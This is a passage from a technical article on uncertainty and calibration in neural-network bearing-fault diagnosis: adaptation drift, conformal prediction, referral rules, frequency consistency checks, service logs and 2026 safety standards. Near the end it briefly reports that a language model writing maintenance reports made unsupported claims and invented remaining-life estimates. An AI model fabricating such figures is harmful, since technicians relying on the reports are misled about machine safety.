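An adapting network can also learn to treat a developing fault as normal. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when vibration is 50% above normal, and a worn bearing increases the vibration by 5% a week. If the normal level stays fixed, the alarm comes in the ninth week. If the monitor resets the normal level each week to the previous week's vibration, the vibration is never more than 5% above normal. After 20 weeks it has risen to 2.7 times its original level without an alarm.

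A network that trains on its own pseudo-labels can drift in the same way. If it labels the first faint impacts "healthy" and trains on them, it becomes more likely to give slightly stronger ones the same label. Its confidence may stay high while this happens, in which case an uncertainty alarm wouldn't detect the drift.

Liu and colleagues' motor tests give some indirect evidence of how much adaptation can harm fault detection. In the test at 40 newton-metres, half the segments were healthy and half had the ball fault. Four of the adapting methods classified only 52% to 58% of the segments correctly, while the published averages imply about 79% for the network that didn't adapt. At the same load, the four methods reached 94% to 95% when the fault was an off-centre rotor. Both tests used the same healthy segments, so the four methods recognised at most about a quarter of the ball-fault segments,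 compared with at least 58% without adaptation.

The figures don't show how many of the misclassified segments the networks classified as healthy. The ball fault also appeared suddenly, so the test did not cover gradual wear. When the motor returned to a familiar load, all four methods recognised the fault almost every time.

The frozen copy in Liu and colleagues' method gives some protection because its pseudo-labels don't drift. But if it labels early damage as healthy with high confidence, the adapting copy learns the same mistake. The load check won't catch slow wear either. In their tests, a new segment starts every 16 readings at 12,800 readings a second, so the previous 50 segments cover only about 0.14 seconds, which is too short for damage that develops over weeks to change noticeably.

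Engineers sometimes have to adapt the network. In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024), a maintenance job changed the system, so the earlier fault-free recordings no longer represented normal running. Engineers can reduce the risk of adapting by updating the network only after a known change like this, once an inspection has confirmed that the machine is healthy. Keeping the original network running alongside the new one also helps, as does testing every update on stored recordings of real faults before using it.

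### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses that includes the true one at a rate the engineer chooses. It works with any trained classifier, even one whose probabilities aren't calibrated. The steps below use nine calibration bearings with one segment each.

1. Choose $\alpha$, the share of cases in which the set may leave out the true condition. Here it is 10%.
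2. Run the network on the $n$ calibration segments. Score each one as 1 minus the probability given to its true condition. Suppose the scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold. Here that is $\lceil10\times0.9\rceil=9$, so the threshold is 0.70.
4. For a new segment, include every condition whose score is no higher than the threshold. Here that means every condition with a probability of at least 30%.

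If the network gives a new segment 55% for "healthy", 35% for a ball fault and 10% for the other faults together, the set is {healthy, ball fault}. If it gives an inner-race fault 92%, the set contains only that fault. If the probabilities are 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, the set is empty, and the monitoring system needs a rule for that case, such as calling a technician.

The guarantee holds because, if the new bearing is drawn in the same way as the nine others, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The set can leave out the true condition only when the new score is the highest, which has a one-in-ten chance of happening. Nine bearings are too few for 95% coverage, because the formula then requires the tenth-lowest score and there are only nine. The threshold is therefore infinite, and every set contains every condition.

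This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The condition fails if the calibration segments come from the training bearings, or if the new case involves a new load, a failing sensor or a fault missing from the calibration data.

Coverage can fall when a machine's operating regime changes. In *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems*, Bùi diagnosed four components of a hydraulic test rig at once, with 144 possible combinations of their conditions. The calibration and test data contained different combinations, each with ten operating cycles. One method, based on random forests, aimed to cover all four components over all ten cycles in 95% of cases. It achieved 94.6% when the rig was running steadily, but only 83.0% on cycles in which the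 rig might not yet have settled.

Bùi also found that a coverage rate is easy to misread. When each component's set had a coverage target of 95%, all four sets were right together in only about 82% of cycles, close to the $0.95^4=81.5\%$ expected if their errors were independent. All the sets were right across ten cycles only about half the time. To correct this, Bùi calibrated on the worst score among all components and cycles in a group. The resulting sets contained an average of 14 of the 144 possible combinations of component states with random forests, but 104 with logistic regression, which is too many to be of much use to an operator.

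Prediction sets can reach their target coverage even when the classifier is almost useless. In *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five networks on Case Western bearings and tested them on bearings from Southeast University in China, then did the reverse. With four classes, accuracy was only 24% to 36%. The sets still reached their target coverage because the labelled calibration segments came from the same dataset as the test segments.

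At a target of 90%, the sets contained between 3.0 and 3.8 of the four conditions on average. A rule that ignored the signal and included each condition 90% of the time would average 3.6, and three of the ten results had larger sets than that. The engineer should therefore report set size along with coverage, and count how many healthy machines an operator would open because the set included a fault.

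### Coverage for rare faults

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is an average over all cases. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes it from conditional coverage, the stronger requirement that the rate hold for each kind of input. The difference matters for rare faults. Among 1,000 machines, prediction sets with 95% coverage can omit the true condition for 50. If 20 of the machines are faulty, the sets could omit the fault in all 20 and still meet the target.

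Class-by-class calibration prevents this by giving each class its own threshold. To decide whether an inner-race fault belongs in the set, the engineer compares its score only with those of calibration bearings that had an inner-race fault. If the network tends to give the correct fault a low probability for these bearings, the threshold rises, and the set includes the fault even when its probability is small.

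In Chen and Zeng's tests on weld photographs, one network had an ECE of only 0.0096 but recognised just half the defects. They used this network to compare ordinary and class-by-class conformal prediction, with a person checking every weld whose prediction set was empty or contained both answers. When a check cost ten times the usual price, the ordinary version labelled 6.9% of the defects as defects, and the class-by-class version labelled 86.9%.

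The gap in missed defects was smaller than these figures suggest. Passing all the other defects as sound would have cost about 61 units per weld, but the ordinary version cost 23.4 in total. It can have passed at most 35% of the defects, so it must have sent most defects to a person. The class-by-class version passed at most 13% and cost less overall, at 15.6.

A guarantee for each class requires more fault data. Limiting omissions to a share $\alpha$ takes at least $1/\alpha-1$ independent calibration cases per class, which means 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With three types of bearing fault and a limit of 1%, that is 297 faulty bearings and 99 healthy ones, while the whole Paderborn dataset has 32 bearings. Chen and Zeng had 49 defects for calibration and used about half of them to set the threshold, too few to guarantee an omission rate below about 4%. Treating all faults as one class reduces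 the requirement to 99 faulty bearings, but the guarantee then covers faults on average, so a rare type may be missed more often.

### Choosing a repair

| What the test shows | Repair to try | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence is too high or too low by a similar degree for every class | Temperature scaling | Labelled recordings of new bearings under the conditions of service |
| Only some classes are badly calibrated | Vector scaling, or a separate adjustment of the fault probability | More labelled bearings, including enough from each affected class |
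| Calibration fails at particular noise levels, loads or speeds | A temperature that depends on the input or the operating condition | Labelled recordings at each noise level, load or speed |
| The machine runs under a new condition and nobody has labelled its data | Weighted temperature scaling (CPCS) | Labelled old recordings and unlabelled new ones that partly resemble them |
| Accuracy has fallen under a new condition | Selective adaptation | New recordings from a machine that an inspection has found healthy, and stored fault recordings for checking each update |
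| The network often can't decide between conditions | Conformal prediction | At least $1/\alpha-1$ independent, labelled cases drawn in the same way as those in service |
| The sets leave out a rare fault too often | Class-by-class conformal prediction | The same number of cases for every class |
| A new fault looks healthy to the network | None of these; try another sensor or retrain with examples of the fault | Recordings in which the fault is visible |

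## Acting on the confidence: run, inspect or refer

For each machine, a diagnostic system gives the operator a fault probability and a score that rises when the signal is unfamiliar. The operator can then keep the machine running, inspect or stop it, or refer the case to a person or a further test.

### The three-way rule

The operator compares the fault probability, calibrated and corrected for the base rate of faults, with the inspection threshold, which was 1% in the earlier example. Warning of unfamiliar input requires a separate score, such as predictive entropy or vacuity, calculated before the base-rate correction. The threshold for this score comes from the calibration bearings.

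| Fault probability | Unfamiliar input? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | no | Keep running |
| Below the threshold | yes | Refer |
| Above the threshold | no | Inspect, or stop if the machine can't wait |
| Above the threshold | yes | The same, but don't rely on the type of fault named |

Whether the operator can wait also depends on cost. Suppose a machine has a 30% fault probability, 5% of such faults cause a failure within a day, and a failure costs $2 million. Each day of waiting then costs $30,000 on average, so the operator should stop the machine if a day's lost production costs less than that. If stopping is itself dangerous, as with a pump that cools a reactor, the operator has to start a backup first.

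Zhou and colleagues send every segment above the uncertainty limit to an expert before the network gives a diagnosis. This works if the expert answers at once, but if there is a two-day queue, a machine with a 40% fault probability waits for a review when it already needs an inspection. The table avoids this delay by putting the fault probability check first.

### When "healthy" comes with a warning

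If a classifier gives a fault probability of 0.1% for an unfamiliar signal, the true probability could be much higher, because the classifier's calibration was tested on other kinds of signal. The operator therefore doesn't know whether the machine is safe to run, and a quick review costs very little compared with a failure.

If an analyst's review costs $100 and always finds a fault in time, it pays for itself when the probability of a fault exceeds about one in 20,000. If the analyst finds only one fault in ten, the threshold is still only one in 2,000. To justify running the machine without a review, the operator would need evidence that faults are rarer than that among machines with unfamiliar signals, which a test on a few dozen bearings cannot provide.

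Zhou and colleagues list three reasons for a high uncertainty score: a corrupted signal from a known condition, irrelevant data, and a fault that was missing from training. A referral can work through them from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

1. Check the sensor and its cable, then record again.
2. Compare the speed and load with the range covered by the tests. If they lie outside it, return the machine to a tested speed and load, if possible, and record there.
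3. Take a recording of several seconds and look for the known fault frequencies in its envelope spectrum.
4. Ask an analyst to decide between an inspection and continued running, with a date for the next recording.

The system also needs a rule for referrals that nobody answers. If they drop off the list, the machine keeps running by default, and this will happen most often when the analysts are busiest. Setting a deadline after which an unanswered referral becomes an inspection prevents this. A sensor that delivers no usable signal should also trigger a referral.

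### The referral load

A plant that records 100 segments a day from each of 100 machines has 10,000 segments to check daily. If all the machines are in familiar conditions, every warning is a mistake. In the Case Western comparison by Jalayer and colleagues, the best ensemble wrongly flagged 10.3% of familiar segments with the stricter of its two thresholds and 1.8% with the looser one. The table applies those rates to the plant's segments, with five minutes allowed for each review. The last column adds ten segments a day from a new kind of fault.

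| Threshold | Mistaken referrals a day | Hours of review | Unknown-fault segments not flagged | Share of referrals due to the new fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 1,030 | 86 | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Looser | 180 | 15 | 10.9% | 4.7% |

The stricter threshold would need eleven analysts working eight hours a day, and the looser one would need two. But the looser threshold lets through more than four times as many segments with an unknown fault. Jalayer and colleagues accept that critical applications may justify the stricter threshold, but they consider the looser one more practical because of the cost of human review. Their test had five familiar segments for every unknown one. In a plant the ratio may be thousands to one, so even a small rate of mistaken flags would produce most of the review work.

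These figures count each segment as a separate case, but an operator makes decisions about whole machines. A machine with a new fault produces 100 segments a day, and if the flags were independent, either threshold would flag most of them. It would therefore make sense to refer a machine only after several of its segments are flagged.

### Combining segments

Suppose the system refers a machine only if at least five of ten successive segments are flagged. The plant's 10,000 daily segments form 1,000 groups of ten. If each familiar segment has a 10.3% chance of a flag, independently of the others, the chance of five or more flags in a group is 0.19%. Daily referrals fall from 1,030 to about two.

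Real flags are not independent. For example, an unusually stiff mounting can make all of one machine's segments look unfamiliar. In the extreme case, about ten of the 100 machines get a flag on every segment and the others never do. Grouping then still leaves 103 referrals a day, all for the same few machines. The next table shows how quickly the benefit of grouping shrinks as the flags within a group become more alike. The two middle rows assume that the flag rate follows a beta distribution across groups.

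| Correlation between flags in a group | Mistaken referrals a day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 94 |
| 1 | 103 |

An engineer can tell which row applies by counting each machine's flags over a few weeks. If the same machines are flagged every day, inspecting each one once may show whether they are healthy, and the engineer can then add their recordings to the calibration data.

Combining probabilities raises the same problem, with worse consequences. Suppose one machine in ten is faulty, and each segment from a particular machine is three times as probable if the machine is healthy as if it is faulty. One segment lowers the fault probability from 10% to 3.6%. Multiplying the ratios of ten segments as if they were independent gives $3^{10}=59{,}049$ and a fault probability of 0.0002%. But if the ten segments carry only as much information as two independent ones, the correct fault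 probability is 1.2%. The operator should then inspect the machine, because 1.2% is above the 1% threshold, although the multiplied figure is far below it.

A safer approach is to reduce each machine's segments to one score, such as the average log-odds or the share of flagged segments, and calibrate that score on machines that weren't in the training data. The calibration then accounts for the correlation between segments, so the engineer doesn't have to estimate it. But each machine counts as only one case, so the engineer needs many machines.

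Spreading the segments over time also helps. Ten 43-millisecond segments recorded back to back cover less than half a second and will be very similar. At 100 segments a day, ten cover about 2.4 hours and may include changes of load or temperature. Spreading them out delays the alarm, so a segment with a very high fault probability should still lead to immediate action.

Grouping can also hide a faint fault. If a new fault raises a flag on 30% of segments and the flags are independent, the five-in-ten rule catches it in only 15% of groups. Requiring two flags instead of five would catch it in 85% of groups but would produce far more mistaken referrals.

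### Checking a diagnosis against the bearing's geometry

No confidence threshold can catch an error made with high confidence, so catching one requires other information.

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed DENet (Diagnostic Evidence Network), which predicts a frequency as well as a diagnosis. For a faulty bearing, the network is trained to predict the rate at which the fault should produce impacts, calculated from the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed. For a healthy bearing, the target is the shaft's rotation rate. In service, the software compares the predicted frequency with the theoretical one for the diagnosed fault, which doesn't require knowing the bearing's true condition. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, a Paderborn bearing with an outer-race fault should produce 76.3 impacts a second, and one with an inner-race fault 123.7. If the network diagnoses an outer-race fault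 but predicts 120 hertz, its two outputs are inconsistent.

The network could pass this test by memorising one frequency per fault. To discourage that, Chen and colleagues stretched or compressed half the training segments in time and changed the target frequency to match. They also tested the network on a Jiangnan University dataset with three shaft speeds, where its predicted frequencies were off by 6.1 hertz on average, compared with 9.4 hertz for the best fixed value per fault. Adding the frequency output and a third output, which marks bursts of vibration within the segment, didn't measurably reduce accuracy with any of four network designs.

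The next table gives the AUROC for telling wrong fault diagnoses from right ones.

| Score | Paderborn | Jiangnan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax confidence | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| Frequency gap | 0.970 | 0.871 |
| Both combined | 0.984 | 0.971 |

Softmax confidence was the better score on both datasets, and adding the frequency gap hardly improved it. The gap is more useful for dividing diagnoses into groups with very different error rates, as these Paderborn results show:

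| Gap between predicted and theoretical frequency | Fault diagnoses | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 Hz | 14,315 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 5 to 10 Hz | 1,720 | 9 | 0.5% |
| 10 to 20 Hz | 658 | 11 | 1.7% |
| Over 20 Hz | 1,339 | 205 | 15.3% |

Chen and colleagues suggest sending diagnoses with a frequency gap above 10 hertz to an expert. On the Paderborn data, this rule would send 11% of fault diagnoses for review and catch 216 of the 230 errors. Among diagnoses with more than 99% confidence, it would flag 905 and catch seven of the 14 errors, or one error per 129 reviews. On the Jiangnan data, it would catch two of three such errors. The rule therefore catches some errors that a confidence threshold would miss, but the counts are too small to give a reliable rate.

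A large gap is no reason to cancel an inspection, because 85% of the fault diagnoses were right even when the gap was above 20 hertz. Many came from inner-race faults during the part of the shaft's rotation when the impacts are weak.

### What the frequency check cannot find

The check covers only fault diagnoses, so it can't find a missed fault. In the same Paderborn test, the network classified 182 faulty segments as healthy, which is 44% of all its errors. The check covered the other 230 errors, at least 193 of which were healthy segments classified as faulty. The method therefore mainly helps to avoid unnecessary inspections.

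Extending this check to "healthy" diagnoses probably wouldn't help. Of the missed faults, 178 were inner-race faults, and for most of these the network also predicted a frequency close to the shaft's rotation rate, as it would for a healthy bearing. Both outputs depend on the same internal features, so if the fault isn't reflected in those features, both outputs wrongly indicate a healthy bearing. Chen and colleagues conclude that finding such errors requires evidence from outside the shared part of the network.

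A Paderborn segment is also too short to measure how often the impacts repeat. Chen and colleagues think the network probably infers the predicted frequency from other features linked to the fault and the speed, such as how fast the ringing dies away. An envelope spectrum from a four-second recording can separate frequencies 0.25 hertz apart and doesn't depend on the network, so it is a better check on a doubtful "healthy" diagnosis.

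The method needs the correct bearing type and shaft speed, and a fault whose frequency can be calculated. All the damage in these tests was artificial. Chen and colleagues also describe splitting the overlapping segments by class proportions, not by bearing, so error rates on new bearings may be much higher.

Chen and colleagues also used a language model to turn the results into maintenance reports. Even with detailed instructions, 12% of 200 reports contained claims that the results didn't support. Fine-tuning reduced the share to 2%. Some reports from models without fine-tuning included invented estimates of remaining life. Technicians should therefore see the original figures next to any such report.

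### Monitoring in service

Laboratory tests can't show whether the fault probabilities stay accurate in a plant, so the operator needs a log that links each prediction to what technicians later find. Each entry should include the class probabilities before and after correction, the warning score, the speed and load, the model version, and the action taken. After an inspection, the technician adds the bearing's condition, even if nothing was wrong. Keeping the raw recording lets the operator test a later model on the same case.

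The log will be misleading if technicians open only the machines that the model flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 machines are faulty, and the model sends 50 to inspection, where technicians find 15 faults. The log will show a fault in 30% of inspections but omit the five faulty machines among the other 950. A model retrained on these findings would also learn nothing about the missed faults.

Opening some unflagged machines at random would correct this. If technicians open 95 of the 950, each missed fault has a 10% chance of being found, and each one they find represents about ten. But there is a 59% chance that they would find none, and at $20,000 per inspection the audit would cost $1.9 million. Scheduled overhauls are a cheaper source of data because they take place regardless of the model's output. If technicians record the condition of every bearing they remove, the log will gradually come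 to include many machines that the model classified as healthy. These machines may be older than average, so the engineer should compare them with the rest of the fleet before estimating a miss rate.

Some signs that a prediction may be unreliable can be detected without inspecting the machine. In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) predicted nitrogen-oxide emissions for 57 gas turbines, only one of which had emission measurements. They trained a second model to estimate how large the first model's errors were from four signals, including disagreement within an ensemble and distance from the training data. They then converted this estimate into a trust score from 0 to 100.

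Their network also predicts each turbine's next sensor readings. Operators can check these predictions on every turbine, so growing errors can reveal a problem even without emission data. Keeping only the 10% of emission predictions with the highest confidence reduced the average error from 0.202 to 0.070. However, the trust score was trained on errors from a single turbine, and Potts and colleagues couldn't verify it on the other 56 without emission measurements. Similarly, calibrating a diagnostic model on a few bearings doesn't show that its confidence is reliable on others.

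An engineer should repeat the tests when any of these things happens:

- Someone replaces a sensor, moves its mounting, fits a different type of bearing or updates the software.
- The machine starts to run at a speed or load outside the tested range.
- The number of warnings goes beyond its usual range. With an average of 180 a day, independent warnings would rarely exceed 220, but a cold morning can affect every machine at once, so the limit should come from past daily counts.
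- Inspections find more faults than the model predicted. Among 50 independent machines with a stated fault probability of 2%, one fault is expected, and five or more would occur by chance only about once in 300 times.
- A fault turns up in a machine that the model called healthy. Replaying its stored recordings shows whether the signal contained any trace of the fault, and from what date.

### Functional-safety standards in December 2026

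IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a turbine before a bearing fails. A diagnostic network that triggers the shutdown would be part of such a system, but one that only helps to plan maintenance may not be, unless the plant's safety depends on it.

The current edition of IEC 61508 is still the second, published in 2010. Voting on the first part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists it as in development. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

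The third edition divides software into three technology classes to address artificial intelligence. Under the draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard applies as it stands to class I software, but applies to class II only with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III software, though a note allows safety integrity levels, which grade how dependable a safety function must be, for the hardware that runs class III software.

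Two other notes in the draft affect the three-way rule. One allows a person to be part of a safety-related system. That person could be the analyst who reviews referrals, but the standard doesn't cover human factors in detail. The other rules out a final safety integrity level for any single part of a safety function, so the network can't be given one separately from the sensor, the computer and the equipment that stops the machine.

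The extra requirements for class II software are less advanced. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) gives guidance on using AI inside a safety function and on protecting AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions. Its successor, TS 22440, sets requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers the properties, risk factors, methods and architectures of AI in a safety function, for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

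### European machinery law

In 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended both the EU's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Machinery is now exempt from direct application of the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*).

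The Commission has until August 2028 to do so, according to Ståhl and Romani (2026) in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They point out that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but standards can't replace protections missing from the law. They also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could take critical systems out of the high-risk category. The definition matters for a diagnostic network too, because its maker could describe it as a maintenance tool rather than a safety component.

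The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. As adopted, it requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, which could include a network that keeps adapting in service. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the dates from which the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply outside machinery: 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

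None of the published scopes and summaries of these standards and laws provides for using a confidence score alone as safety evidence. IEC 61508 concerns whether a whole safety function reduces risk to a tolerable level, and a network can output 99.9% confidence even when its sensor is loose. The missed-fault rate on independent machines is more direct evidence because it measures the failures that the safety function is supposed to prevent. To also rely on the score, a manufacturer would have to show how often machines are faulty at each stated probability, under the conditions in which they will run.
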